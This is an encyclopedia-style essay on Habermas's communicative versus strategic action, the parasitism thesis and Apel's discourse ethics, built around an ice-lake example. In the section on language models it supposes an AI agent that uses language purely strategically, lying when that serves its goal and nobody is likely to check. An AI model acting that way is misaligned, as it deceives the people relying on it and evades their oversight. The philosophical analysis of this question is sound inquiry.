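# Communicative and strategic rationality, and AI agents trained on human discourse

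## Two ways of using language, and the question about AI

The German philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) distinguished communicative rationality from strategic rationality in his account of how people use language. People reason communicatively when they try to reach agreement by giving each other reasons, and strategically when they work out how to get others to do what they want. Habermas held that the communicative use of language is basic. Rival accounts, some of them from game theory and evolutionary biology, treat the strategic use as basic. The dispute now extends to AI systems that learn to produce language from human writing and then act in the world, partly by talking to people.

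### Habermas and the wider idea of reason

Reference works usually place Habermas in the second generation of the Frankfurt School, the circle of critical social theorists around Max Horkheimer and Theodor W. Adorno. He was also a public figure in Germany for more than seventy years. *Jürgen Habermas* (Pensky, 2026), a review of a book about his public life, follows his newspaper essays from an attack on Martin Heidegger in 1953 to a defence of European unity in November 2025. Habermas died on 14 March 2026, aged 96. He thought his interest in communication might owe something to his childhood, when he had a cleft palate and struggled to speak fluently (*Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

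Habermas's main work, *The Theory of Communicative Action*, appeared in two volumes in 1981. According to *Jürgen Habermas*, Renn's (2026) obituary for the Max Planck Society, its thesis is that reason becomes real only where people seek mutual understanding without coercion, and never in one isolated mind.

Habermas was arguing against a picture of reason that much of modern philosophy and social science had taken for granted. In that picture, a single person faces a world of objects, learns how it works, and uses that knowledge to get what he or she wants. Thomas McCarthy, introducing his English translation of Habermas's *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1984), calls this "cognitive-instrumental" rationality. Max Weber, the sociologist Habermas discusses at greatest length, ranked types of action by how much the actor takes into account (means, ends, values, consequences) and put the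 calculating pursuit of ends at the top. On this view, one can criticise little more than a person's choice of means and the factual beliefs behind it. Horkheimer and Adorno concluded that this kind of reason leads to domination, but Habermas answered that they had mistaken one part of reason for the whole.

This matters for politics because, if reason only selects means, nobody can argue anyone into or out of a goal, and public debate becomes a matter of counting preferences or consulting experts. Habermas wanted to show that people can argue rationally about what is right as well as about what works, and he looked for evidence in ordinary conversation.

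### Three kinds of action

Suppose two colleagues, Mara and Jonas, are walking beside a frozen lake. Jonas steps towards the edge, and Mara says, "The ice is thin."

Describing what Mara might be doing requires a classification of actions. *On the Pragmatics of Communication* (Habermas, 1998), a collection that includes the central chapter of the 1981 book, classifies actions by whether they involve other people and whether the person acting aims to succeed or to reach an understanding. The examples in the table are from the lake.

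| | Oriented toward success | Oriented toward reaching understanding |
|---|---|---|
| **Nonsocial** | Instrumental action: Mara drills a hole to measure the ice | (no entry) |
| **Social** | Strategic action: Mara gets Jonas off the lake because she wants it to herself | Communicative action: Mara and Jonas talk over whether the ice will hold, and act on what they agree |

Instrumental action follows technical rules and is judged by how efficiently it changes a state of affairs. Strategic action follows rules of rational choice and is judged by how well it influences the decisions of another person who is also choosing rationally. In communicative action, the participants coordinate their plans "not through egocentric calculations of success but through acts of reaching understanding". The fourth cell is empty because reaching an understanding takes at least two people.

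People can pursue their own goals in communicative action. Mara and Jonas may want different things from the afternoon, but each pursues their goal only on the condition that their plans fit together on the basis of a shared view of the situation. Neither can impose that view on the other. Jonas might give in to a threat, but he could not regard giving in as agreement.

Habermas meant the distinction to classify real actions, not to provide two descriptions that fit every action. He believed that speakers can usually tell whether their own aim is to influence someone or to come to an understanding. This is a strong assumption, since people often have mixed motives and are not always honest with themselves about them.

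He also tended to describe strategic actors as egoists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* reports that many critics have objected that strategic action doesn't require selfishness and that strategic actors can cooperate stably. The critics seem right, and the distinction still holds without the assumption of selfishness. A doctor who frightens a patient into giving up smoking acts strategically, even if the purpose is kind. The goal is the doctor's own in the sense that the doctor set it without giving the patient a say.

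### What a speaker does in saying something

Habermas drew on the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin to find the difference between communicative and strategic action in speech itself. Austin separated three acts in a single utterance. Mara says that the ice is thin (the locutionary act). In saying it, she warns Jonas (the illocutionary act). By saying it, she may frighten him, annoy him or bring him back to the path (the perlocutionary act). The illocutionary act can vary while the content stays the same. If Mara said the same sentence to a hydrologist recording ice conditions, it would be a report.

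Habermas distinguishes illocutionary from perlocutionary aims partly by how a hearer recognizes them. Jonas can recognize Mara's illocutionary aim, to warn him, by understanding her sentence in its setting. She could also have made that aim explicit by saying, "I hereby warn you that the ice is thin." Frightening him is a perlocutionary aim, and she couldn't achieve it just by saying, "I hereby frighten you." Jonas can discover an aim of this kind only by working out what Mara intends beyond her words.

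The conditions of success also differ. Mara's warning succeeds when Jonas understands and accepts it. If he then stays ashore, Habermas sees him as keeping an obligation he took on by accepting the warning, rather than showing an effect that Mara produced in him. Fright is different, because the meaning of a warning does not ensure it. Jonas might feel relieved if he had been looking for an excuse not to skate, or even walk out onto the lake if he suspected that Mara did not wish him well.

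In 1981 Habermas went further. Building on a suggestion by the philosopher P. F. Strawson, he reserved the word "perlocutionary" for aims that the speaker has to hide. This is too narrow, because a speaker can sometimes admit such an aim without defeating it, as when Mara says "I'm telling you because I want you to come back". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related complaint that Habermas built the contrast between strategic and communicative action into his redefinition of Austin's terms. Habermas later allowed that people acting communicatively may also pursue further effects, so long as they pursue their illocutionary aims without reservation. Austin's wider sense is more useful, since it counts whatever a speaker brings about by speaking as a perlocutionary act, whether or not the speaker admits it.

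### Three ways to say no

Jonas does not have to accept what Mara tells him. According to Habermas, anyone who speaks to reach an understanding raises three "validity claims" at once, and the hearer can reject any of them. Each claim concerns a different "world", meaning a domain of things that speakers can refer to and disagree about.

Jonas can reply, "No, it's twenty centimetres thick. I drilled it this morning." He is then disputing whether the statement is true, which is a question about the objective world of facts.

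Jonas can reply, "I've run the rescue team here for ten years, and you have no business lecturing me about ice." He is disputing whether Mara was right to speak to him this way, given the norms between them, and not how thick the ice is. Those norms belong to what Habermas calls the social world. Habermas thinks even a plain report involves a claim that the speaker is right to make it. He points out that people call reports "out of place" and disclosures hurtful, and he infers that a statement of fact sets up a relation between two people that the hearer can refuse.

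Or Jonas can say, "You don't believe that. You just want me back at my desk." He is then disputing Mara's sincerity. His challenge is about her subjective world, the beliefs, feelings and intentions to which she has privileged access.

A speaker's claims to truth and sincerity can fail separately. If Mara believes the ice is thick but says it is thin, and it is in fact thin, her statement is true but she is still lying. If she instead misreads the gauge and reports the wrong thickness, she is sincere even though her statement is false. The two claims are easy to confuse because anyone who asserts something also presents herself as believing it, which is why "The ice is thin, but I don't believe it is" sounds absurd.

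Habermas argues that hearers can always reject an utterance by disputing any of these three claims, but this does not rule out others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the objection that one may also reject an utterance for its volume or style, and judges the argument for "three and only three" circular. Habermas also excluded relevance because he held that it concerns how a remark fits a whole conversation, which a hearer cannot settle by saying yes or no to a single speech act. The list is best taken as a working scheme that identifies three common complaints, which call for different answers.

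For Habermas, the point of a validity claim is the guarantee that the speaker could support it with reasons, as Mara implies she could if Jonas questioned her warning. Usually he will not ask, because they share a background of unspoken knowledge and habits, the lifeworld, that lets most remarks pass without comment. If he does object and she cannot settle the matter in a word or two, they can break off the conversation, one of them can turn to threats or tricks, or they can argue the point on its merits. Habermas uses "discourse" as a technical term for this last option.

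### The same words as a trick

In another version, the office is holding an ice-fishing contest. Mara knows that the ice is thick, but she wants to keep Jonas away from the best spot, so she tells him, "The ice is thin."

The words are the same, and so is the illocutionary act, because she is still warning him. For the trick to work, Jonas has to understand and accept the warning, just as he would an honest one, without finding out its purpose. If she said, "The ice is thin, and I'm telling you so that I can have the perch," the trick would fail. Habermas calls this concealed strategic action. His parasitism thesis is that strategic uses of language depend on communicative use, but not the reverse. He drew it from the fact that the trick works only if the warning succeeds.

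Concealed strategy need not involve a false statement. Suppose the ice really is thin and Mara knows it, but she says so only to clear the lake and would have said the same if the ice were a metre thick. Jonas could check the thickness and find that she was right. To detect her strategy, he would have to know what she would have said in other circumstances.

Strategic speech can also be open. If Mara says, "Get off the ice or I'll tell the boss where you spend your afternoons", she makes her aim plain, but she threatens Jonas with a penalty instead of offering a claim whose reasons he could examine. Habermas calls such a threat a claim to power and counts it as strategic.

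### Language models, agents and three possible answers

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers make one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of mostly human writing. After each prediction, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. The writing includes sincere warnings about thin ice, false warnings, and stories in which one character fools another with a false warning. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves, using examples of good answers, ratings from people or other models, and rewards for completing tasks. The model becomes an agent when developers give it a goal and tools, such as a web browser, an email account or the means to run code, and let it repeatedly act, read the result and choose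 the next step without a person approving each one. Such an agent may have to negotiate with a supplier or report to its owner on how the work went.

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the influential orthogonality thesis, according to which an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Habermas's theory is relevant to this thesis if mastering language and argument already commits a speaker to something.

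Suppose Jonas asks an AI agent on his phone about the lake, and it replies, "The ice is thin." There are three broad views of what has happened.

One possibility is that the model has inherited the norms of discourse. It learned from the writing of people who back up their assertions when challenged, take back what they cannot defend, and consider it wrong to give a false warning. In learning to continue such writing, the model may have acquired the same dispositions, so that it gives a warning only when it has grounds and explains them when Jonas asks.

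Another possibility is that the model uses discourse purely strategically. Human writing is also full of sales talk, propaganda and lies, and a good predictor of text must be able to continue those too. On this view the model has learned how people react to warnings, and it warns Jonas whenever keeping him ashore serves its goal. It might still tell the truth nearly all the time, because people stop listening to a source that misleads them. On an ordinary day its answers could match, word for word, those of a model that had inherited the norms. The two would differ when a false warning would serve the strategic model's goal and nobody was likely to check.

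On the remaining view, the model is not a participant at all, and its output is more like a crack running across the ice. Jonas may do well to heed it, but nobody has vouched for anything, and there is no speaker to whom he could object, "you don't mean that." Reinhard Karger states this conclusion in the title of a newspaper article, *Chatbots are not conversation partners* (Karger, 2025).

Habermas took a similar view in his last public remarks on AI. Researchers at Google DeepMind had built a tool to help groups of people with opposing political views find common ground, and had named it the "Habermas Machine" without asking him. In April 2025 he objected that they had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name as advertising, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), which relays a report in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.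 According to Renn, Habermas objected because he was convinced that people cannot delegate human understanding to a machine. This is an objection to handing over a task that citizens ought to do themselves. It leaves open whether an agent that warns, promises and bargains is making claims for which it has to answer.

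## Habermas's argument that strategic speech depends on communicative speech

In a 1976 essay, Habermas took the parasitism thesis for granted. He treated action aimed at understanding as fundamental, and conflict, competition and strategic action in general as derived from it, "without undertaking to demonstrate it here". Plot (2009), in *Communicative Action’s Democratic Deficit*, quotes this line and calls it a leap of faith. Habermas tried to demonstrate the thesis in 1981, in about ten pages that rely on the difference between warning Jonas and frightening him.

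Habermas needed this argument because he wanted to use speech as his model of action oriented toward understanding, yet he conceded that people use words to steer one another in countless cases. If steering people is as basic a use of language as reaching understanding with them, speech is a poor model for such action.

### The argument step by step

Habermas does not number his steps, but they run roughly as follows.

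1. Speaking and reaching an understanding explain each other. Nobody could say what it is for two people to come to an understanding without referring to speech, or what it is to use a sentence to communicate without referring to understanding. Habermas therefore calls understanding the "inherent telos", or built-in end, of human language.
2. An understanding in this sense is an agreement that both people hold for reasons, which rules out giving in to a threat.
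3. An utterance itself shows its illocutionary aim, whereas a perlocutionary aim lies in the speaker's further plans.
4. A speaker who wants to produce a further effect by speaking must first get the illocutionary act across. If Jonas did not understand Mara, she could not use her words to move him off the lake.
5. The illocutionary act does not need the further effect. People often speak without any such plan, so it must be possible to explain what a warning is without mentioning the plans it might serve.
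6. Strategic speakers therefore take acts that serve understanding and put them to work for their own success. The use of language to reach understanding is the "original mode", and the instrumental use is parasitic on it.

Habermas calls understanding the "telos" of language in roughly the sense that the point of a promise is that the promiser keeps it, whatever a particular promiser has in mind. He denies that language is a means people use to reach understanding, so he isn't making a claim about what most speakers want.

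The argument depends mostly on its fourth and fifth steps, according to which a speaker can give a warning without getting a particular effect, but cannot get that effect by means of a warning without giving one. This seems right, or nearly so. But the conclusion is about communicative action, in which people coordinate their plans by agreement, and an illocutionary act such as a warning involves much less than that. Habermas says that speech acts have a "relative independence" from communicative action, which is why strategic speakers can detach and reuse them. He adds that the meaning of what people say still points back to communicative action, but critics dispute this.

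### The lie as a test case

Lying is the example that best fits the argument. Mara's trick at the fishing contest works only if Jonas accepts her warning about the ice, and he will accept it only if he supposes she is warning him sincerely, as people ordinarily do. If everyone at the contest treated remarks about the ice as tactics, her warning would fail. She must also seem able to support her claim if he asks.

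Habermas's other examples include a commander who orders an attack so that his own troops will rush into a trap, someone who proposes a $3,000 bet to embarrass a person, and a host who tells a story late in the evening to keep a guest from leaving. The host need not say anything false, since he hides only his reason for telling the story. According to Habermas, people suspected of hiding their aims in this way explain themselves, deny it or apologize, because otherwise the others will feel deceived and start acting strategically in turn. These reactions are fair evidence of what friends expect of each other, but weaker evidence of what people expect at a market stall, where the buyer assumes that the seller has a purpose and listens anyway.

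One variant of the lie causes trouble for the argument. Suppose Mara wants Jonas to go out on the ice and knows that he distrusts her. She tells him that the ice is thin, and he goes out because he concludes that she is trying to keep the lake for herself. Jonas understood the warning and rejected it, as Mara intended. So a speaker can steer a hearer with words without the hearer accepting anything. Jonas did have to know what a warning is and what an honest one would have meant, but he did not have to trust her.

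Habermas tends not to separate understanding from acceptance in his account of when a speech act succeeds. An ordinary lie works only if the hearer both understands and accepts it, but a double bluff, in which the speaker tells the truth expecting to be disbelieved, is equally strategic and requires only that the hearer understand.

### The complaint about Austin's terms

Many critics think that Habermas reached his conclusion by changing Austin's concept of perlocution. *Habermas, lecteur de J. L. Austin* (Roman 2016), a French critique of the argument, describes the changes. For Austin, a perlocutionary effect could be intended or unintended, and a speaker could persuade or even mislead people for the sake of a cause. Habermas's narrower sense excludes unintended effects and those sought for a cause. Once "perlocutionary" covers only hidden aims pursued for personal success, the claim that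 perlocutionary acts exploit a hearer's good faith follows largely from the definition.

The sociologist Jeffrey Alexander, whom Plot quotes, points out that in Austin's scheme, frightening someone by warning him depends on his understanding the warning. Alexander takes this to show that Austin was connecting the two acts, whereas Habermas uses them to separate two types of action.

In 1985 Erling Skjei raised a deeper objection, which Roman takes up. If only the speaker's hidden purpose separates strategic from communicative speech, then whether an utterance aims at understanding depends on the speaker and not on anything in language. Roman imagines a man who promises a woman that he will help with repairs in her home, and keeps his word, in the secret hope of seducing her. He has still made a real promise, and would have done so even if he had then failed to turn up.

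Habermas replied that the structure of speech stays the same however an individual uses it, and that manipulation succeeds only because hearers expect sincerity. Roman finds this unconvincing, and rightly objects that the role of illocutionary acts in manipulation does not show that strategic speech is a corruption of communicative speech. A bank robber depends on being able to walk to the bank, but that does not show that walking is originally honest. Illocutionary acts might likewise be neutral, equally available to honest and dishonest speakers. The speech-act argument cannot rule this out by itself, and Habermas relied on his theory of meaning to do so. In that theory, understanding a speech act involves knowing what would make it acceptable. If that theory is correct, a liar's words refer to reasons just as an honest person's do.

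Roman also denies that a speaker must get the illocutionary act across at all. In one example, a teacher says "Be quiet", and two pupils who think she means someone else stop talking anyway because they had finished. This is a weak counterexample, since the teacher got what she wanted by luck rather than by speaking. In a better one, a teacher shouts the order mainly so that colleagues in the next rooms will admire his authority. Just then it begins to snow, and the class falls silent to watch, so the colleagues are impressed although the pupils never obeyed. But the colleagues recognized the shout as an order, so the teacher still influenced them through an illocutionary act they understood. Habermas had allowed for something like this when he wrote that a speech act can be communicative between speaker and hearer and still have a strategic effect on third parties.

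The most sweeping rejection comes from Steinhoff (2009), who holds in *The Philosophy of Jürgen Habermas* that every argument against reducing communicative action to strategic action fails. The reduction is appealing because a person who wants to reach an agreement has a goal and talks in order to achieve it, so her action appears to fit the older account of action as the pursuit of ends. Habermas had argued against the reduction that a speaker cannot bring about agreement as she might bring about fright, by causing a state in the hearer. For example, if Mara paid Jonas to nod, he would not have agreed with her.

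That is true, but it proves less than Habermas wanted. Many goals depend on another person's free decision. Someone who proposes marriage chooses the evening and the restaurant with care, but would take no pleasure in a yes given out of fear. This is still the pursuit of an end, if the end includes the other person's free assent. Steinhoff's side therefore has the stronger case on whether communicative action is goal-directed. The distinction between communicative and strategic action remains, though, because a person who will accept only a reasoned yes behaves differently from one who will get a yes by any means.

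### Threats and orders

Everything so far concerns covert strategic action. Mara's open threat to report Jonas to the boss is harder to fit into the argument, because Jonas does not mistake it for an attempt to reach an understanding, and the threat can work without that mistake.

Karl-Otto Apel, Habermas's long-time philosophical ally, pressed this objection. Filipiak (2017), in *Strategic actions according to Jürgen Habermas*, explains that Apel accepted the priority of communicative action but thought Habermas had shown it only for covert strategy. A covert manipulator implicitly defers to honest argument by imitating it, but it is unclear why an open one, who doesn't imitate it, should recognize that agreement comes first. Apel looked for the answer in what people presuppose when they argue, rather than in how lying works.

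A threat also needs belief, since Jonas has to think that Mara would really go to the boss. But he can judge that from her temper and her interests without taking her word for it, so the need for belief doesn't by itself support Habermas's argument.

Simple commands raise the same difficulty, as Habermas recognized in 1981. He considered someone who tells another person to stop smoking, without any rule or office that authorizes the demand. Habermas argued that the hearer understands the demand if he knows what he would have to do and why the speaker expects him to comply. To know why, he must know about penalties or rewards, which the words themselves don't supply. Habermas contrasted this with a flight attendant who tells passengers to put out their cigarettes. She raises a validity claim because she appeals to safety regulations whose validity a passenger could dispute, whereas the first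 speaker makes only a claim to power.

This analysis damages the argument because it describes utterances that people understand even though the speaker offers no reason that anyone could examine. Roman recounts that Habermas later decided he had distinguished too sharply between bare and authorized commands, which differ in degree. A person told to "sit down" can usually see why the speaker feels entitled to say so, even if he would not accept those reasons as good. Habermas called such reasons "publicly intelligible" and reclassified most simple commands as communicative action in a weak sense. He still classed commands that demand pure submission as strategic.

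The change saves the claim that commands involve understanding, but makes it much weaker. If hearers reach a weak form of understanding just by seeing why somebody expects obedience, then much of what Habermas had called strategic speech depends on understanding only in the sense that the hearer has to grasp the message, which hardly anyone would deny.

### Friendly aims and mixed motives

Habermas illustrated perlocutionary acts with verbs such as "mislead", "offend" and "humiliate". Plot complains that he always picks such examples, although a speaker can just as well aim to encourage, console or give hope. If Jonas has lost his nerve after a fall, Mara may tell him the ice thickness mainly to restore his confidence. Her purpose goes beyond what her words mean, so on the 1981 definitions her remark should count as strategic, yet it would be odd to call it a perversion.

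Plot's main case is democratic politics. A candidate has the strategic aim of winning, and the way to win is to reach an understanding with a majority of voters. Plot argues that it is a mistake to ask whether the candidate's speech is strategic or communicative, because neither aim makes sense without the other.

Habermas answered such objections in two ways. First, he divided perlocutionary effects into three classes, which both Roman and Filipiak describe. Some effects follow from the meaning of the act, as when someone promises to come and then does. Others depend on circumstances, such as the hearer's surprise or alarm. The third class contains effects that the speaker can achieve only by hiding the aim, and only these mark strategic action. Mara's attempt to cheer Jonas up need not belong to the third class, because it could succeed even if he knew about it.

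He also revised his account to allow speakers further goals, so long as they pursue their illocutionary aims "without reservation". In 1981 he had written that participants pursue illocutionary aims "and only illocutionary aims". Steinhoff objected that people talking to each other nearly always want something besides being understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers the later version.

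A speaker's response to an objection shows whether she has reservations. Suppose Mara wants Jonas off the lake because she worries about him, and she tells him that the ice is thin. He shows her a fresh hole, drilled twenty centimetres deep and still in solid ice. If she spoke without reservation, she lets the matter drop or looks for a real mistake in his measurement. If she instead claims that the hole is in the wrong place, then that a storm is coming, then that his wife has called, until something persuades him to leave, she was never offering him a claim to assess. This way of distinguishing communicative from strategic speech handles friendly aims and mixed motives well. But it makes the type of action depend on what the speaker would do if challenged, which a hearer often cannot find out.

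These revisions improve Habermas's classification but weaken his proof, which relied on Austin's distinction between illocutionary and perlocutionary acts to separate communicative from strategic speech. The revisions allow a speaker to pursue perlocutionary effects while acting communicatively, so Austin's distinction no longer separates the two kinds of speech.

Habermas's picture of strategic actors as egoists raises a similar problem. Critics including the political scientist James Johnson, the philosopher Joseph Heath and the political theorist Adrian Blau say that such actors can be unselfish and can cooperate stably. Filipiak reports Johnson's view that Habermas's picture is too negative because he defined strategic action by contrast with communicative action. Filipiak answers that Habermas never meant to belittle strategic action, only to show that language has a potential for reason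 in it. Johnson's point still matters for the parasitism thesis, because if people who each pursue their own ends can cooperate for years, they might have enough reason to speak truthfully most of the time, and the trust that liars exploit would not have to come from communicative action.

### Weak and strong communicative action

Habermas also faced the worry that he had confused understanding what someone says with agreeing with them about how to act. He responded by distinguishing weak from strong communicative action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, speakers in the weak form offer reasons about how the world is, and in the strong form they also offer reasons based on shared norms, which are supposed to bind their wills.

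In the weak form, speakers reach an understanding about a fact, which each can then use for private purposes. For example, Mara tells Jonas that the ice is eight centimetres thick, and he believes her and decides for himself whether to risk it. In the strong form, the hearer accepts an obligation that holds even when he would rather do otherwise. Jonas takes on such an obligation if Mara says he ought to stay off the ice because it isn't fair to make the rescue team come out for him, and he accepts that.

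Mara's false warning works only if Jonas believes she is telling the truth as she sees it. It doesn't depend on any shared idea of fairness, and it would work equally well between strangers who owed each other nothing. So the lie argument supports, at most, the claim that strategic speech depends on the weak form of communicative speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Habermas left it unclear which form he meant by the normal use of language. His social theory requires the strong form, because he wanted to explain how talk creates commitments that hold a society together.

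According to the encyclopedia, most commentators agree that Habermas's argument failed to establish his thesis, but they draw different conclusions from this. Steinhoff returns to the traditional theory, in which people act rationally when they choose means to their ends. Blau also thinks the argument fails, but he still regards the distinction between communicative and strategic action as useful and defensible. Heath thinks a different argument can support something like Habermas's conclusion, because instrumental reasoning alone cannot account for the use of language.

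### Conceptual, historical and collective dependence

Part of the trouble is that "parasitic" can describe three kinds of dependence, and each can hold without the others. The dependence can be conceptual, in that nobody could have the idea of lying without the idea of telling the truth. It can be historical, in that honest speech came first and deceptive speech developed out of it. It can also be collective, in that lies work only while people trust most of what they hear.

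Suppose Viktor rents out fishing huts on a lake, and everything he says about the ice is meant to fill them. He usually tells the truth, because customers who get wet don't come back. But when the ice may be thin and the customer is a tourist leaving the next day, he says it is thick.

Viktor certainly depends on honest speech conceptually. He could not lie to the tourist without knowing what an honest report would be, and the lie would not work on someone who lacked the idea. This version of the thesis is the best established, because both the ordinary lie and the double bluff support it. But it requires only that a liar understand honest speech, and Viktor can understand it and still lie, just as a forger can know what a genuine banknote looks like and print only false ones. The dependence may also run the other way. Habermas holds that a hearer can always challenge a speaker's sincerity,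 and such a challenge makes sense only to people who already know that speakers can be insincere.

The historical version of the claim needs different evidence, because Habermas analysed what speech acts are, and such an analysis cannot settle whether honest or deceptive uses came first in human evolution or come first in a child's life. Even if honest use came first in both, people could still use language strategically later. Viktor's parents may have taught him to talk by truthfully naming what was in front of him, but he can still use what they taught him to rent out huts.

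The collective version comes closest to Habermas's larger theory. He claimed that nothing could replace language in coordinating people in modern societies, and that the lifeworld is renewed only through action oriented toward understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this necessity is weak because it rests on contingent facts about how such societies work. Some philosophers doubt these facts. Filipiak reports that Apel thought people coordinate by strategic means just as often as by communicative ones, and that Charles Taylor could not see why people should make agreement their guiding principle.

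How much honesty liars need in the people around them also depends on what is at stake. Suppose that the ice is dangerously thin on one day in a hundred, and that Jonas loses one unit by giving up a day's fishing and would lose fifty by falling through. Without a warning, his expected loss from going out is half a unit, so he goes. Now suppose that the ice is thin on only one in twenty of the days when somebody gives a warning. His expected loss from going out on such a day is two and a half units, so he stays at home. Warnings can therefore keep him off the lake even when nineteen in twenty are false, though they must still carry some information about the ice.

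Whatever the exact threshold, it applies to the lake as a whole. If every hut owner, guide and angler spoke as Viktor does on his worst days, his assurances would be useless to him. But he does not control how the others speak, and his own occasional lie hardly changes how much visitors trust what they hear. So he can rely on other people's honesty all his life, as a fare dodger relies on passengers who buy tickets.

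Viktor therefore depends on honest speech in all three ways, yet he speaks strategically in every sentence. Habermas can still say that Viktor makes a claim when he tells the tourist that the ice is thick, and that he owes her reasons for it. If she falls through the ice and survives, she will be right to accuse him of having had no reasons. But her accusation gives Viktor a motive to speak differently only if he cares what she thinks of him or fears what she might do, and if only fear moves him, he is still speaking strategically.

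## Whether the norms of argument bind everyone who argues

Suppose the tourist falls through the ice, survives, and comes back to accuse Viktor. He could walk away, but he answers that she was an adult, that nobody forced her onto the lake, and that every hut owner exaggerates a little. On Karl-Otto Apel's view, by arguing with her Viktor has accepted moral norms that he broke when he lied to her. Apel's argument does not depend on how lies work, so it could succeed even if Habermas's argument for the parasitism thesis fails.

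### Apel's foundation for ethics

Apel called his approach transcendental pragmatics. Immanuel Kant had asked what must be true for a mind to have experience at all, and philosophers call arguments of this kind transcendental. Apel asked what must be true for people to argue at all. In a 1985 essay, which Benhabib and Dallmayr published in English in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (1990), he answered that people who argue must treat one another as members of an ideal community of communication, in which everyone has equal rights and only arguments settle disagreements. No actual group is like this, but Apel holds that anyone who argues seriously has to proceed as though theirs were. He extends this to solitary thought, because someone who thinks a statement is true supposes that it holds for others too.

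Apel concluded that ethics has an ultimate foundation, meaning one that nobody can rationally dispute. He did not mean that people always find it useful to agree. In his view, a moral norm has to be one that everyone concerned could accept on the strength of the reasons for it. If two drug gangs agree to leave each other's trade alone, he argues, their pact has no moral standing, because each gang will break it when that is safe and profitable, threats helped to fix the terms, and the pact was made at the expense of people who had no part in it.

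### Performative contradictions

Apel tries to show that arguers cannot escape these norms by looking for statements whose content denies something that the act of stating them presupposes. He calls such a conflict a pragmatic or performative contradiction. One of his examples is "I hereby assert that I do not exist". The sentence "Viktor does not exist" is not logically contradictory, since it was true before Viktor was born. But if Viktor asserts it of himself, his assertion is evidence that it is false. The test works here because it is obvious that only someone who exists can assert anything.

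Kettner (2017), in *Argumentative Discourse*, defends Apel with an example closer to Viktor's trade. Suppose a man asserts that people may assert whatever serves their interests. If he were right, his hearers would have no reason to take any assertion, including this one, as an attempt to tell them something true. He seems to defeat his own purpose, but only because he defends his principle aloud, and Viktor could follow the same principle without ever mentioning it.

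Apel's most ambitious example is more doubtful. He thinks people also contradict themselves if they deny that they have a duty to recognize all possible arguers as having equal rights. Kettner gives a reason to think so. If arguers could discount certain people from the start, they could remove any disagreement by discounting whoever raised it, and could no longer believe they were finding out which reasons are good.

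This is partly right. If Mara ignores Jonas's measurement of the ice because he is junior to her, she has stopped testing her claim. But this shows only that she must take the measurement into account, which she could do while treating Jonas as a mere source of measurements to whom she owes nothing. Ignoring him would be careless with evidence, but Apel still has to show that it would also wrong Jonas. He must also show that the duty extends to every possible arguer. Slaveholders have argued with one another about slavery without letting slaves speak. Their conclusions were badly supported, but a slaveholder who says that slaves have no right to be heard does not refute himself as plainly as a man who says that he does not exist.

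### The rules of discourse

Habermas used the same test to draw up rules for argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he placed them on three levels. The most basic are rules of logic and consistent usage. Next come sincerity and accountability, so that speakers assert only what they believe and, when challenged, either give reasons or explain why they won't. The remaining rules keep coercion and inequality out of the discussion, and Habermas took his sample of these from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

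1. Anyone who can speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may question any assertion, put forward any assertion, and express their attitudes, wishes and needs.
3. No coercion, internal or external, may keep a speaker from using these rights.

Few real arguments satisfy these rules, since meetings have to end and somebody usually decides who speaks next. Habermas argues that people still rely on the rules when they treat a result as reasonable. Suppose Jonas hears that the whole rescue team agreed the ice is safe, then learns that the captain had threatened to dismiss anyone who disagreed. He will stop treating their agreement as a reason to trust the ice.

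Habermas disagreed with Apel about what the test achieves. According to the encyclopedia, he held that a performative contradiction helps to identify a rule of discourse but does not justify it. Similarly, a linguist can find a rule of grammar by noticing which sentences sound wrong to native speakers. Their reaction is evidence that they follow the rule, but it gives nobody else a reason to follow it. Habermas modelled his project partly on Noam Chomsky's account of linguistic competence. An earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry describes the results as hypothetical, empirical and fallible, and calls the approach "weakly transcendental".

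The norms of argument are still necessary, but only for human societies as we know them. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, assumes that people in every culture argue in some form and that no other practice could serve the same purpose. Both assumptions are plausible, but they are empirical and could be false. Apel wanted a foundation that did not depend on such facts.

### From arguing fairly to treating people fairly

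The rules of discourse concern who may speak and how. Habermas wanted to get from them to a test for moral norms, and he formulated two principles. In their later versions they come to this:

- **(D), the discourse principle:** a norm of action is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discourse.
- **(U), the principle of universalization:** a moral norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept what would foreseeably follow, for each person's interests and values, from people generally keeping to it.

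One possible norm is that hut owners need not mention thin ice unless a customer asks. If all the owners followed it, they would rent out more huts, the rescue team would go out more often, and a tourist would occasionally drown. The norm almost certainly fails (U), which requires that owners, tourists and rescuers could all accept it without pressure, knowing these consequences. Kant would have let Viktor run a similar test in his own head, but Habermas wanted the people concerned to carry it out together, partly because Viktor may misjudge what matters to the others.

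Habermas changed the order of the derivation. In 1983 he tried to derive (U) from the rules of discourse and a weak idea of what it means to justify a norm, and then to infer (D) from (U). In the 1990s he weakened (D) so that it also covered legal norms, and inferred (U) from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly anyone on either side thinks the derivation works, with the possible exception of the philosopher William Rehg.

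Habermas argues that when a discussion excludes nobody, gives everyone an equal chance to speak, and is free of deception and coercion, only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests can decide the outcome. But everyone in a village could agree, after a free and open discussion, to follow the customs of their ancestors, who gave the best fishing places to the oldest families. The villagers would have followed the rules of discourse without weighing everyone's interests equally. One could reply that they haven't really justified their norm, because justifying a norm means showing that it serves everyone equally. (U) does follow from that definition, but mainly because the definition already contains it.

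The political philosopher Seyla Benhabib proposed admitting this openly. According to the encyclopedia, she considered (U) redundant and wanted to support (D) with explicitly moral premises of universal respect and reciprocity. Habermas came to present (U) as a hypothesis that the participants propose and then try out, and he supported it with a theory of how modern societies develop. One critic, Amy Allen, objects that the theory treats European modernity as a higher stage of development, which is awkward for a principle meant to be neutral between cultures.

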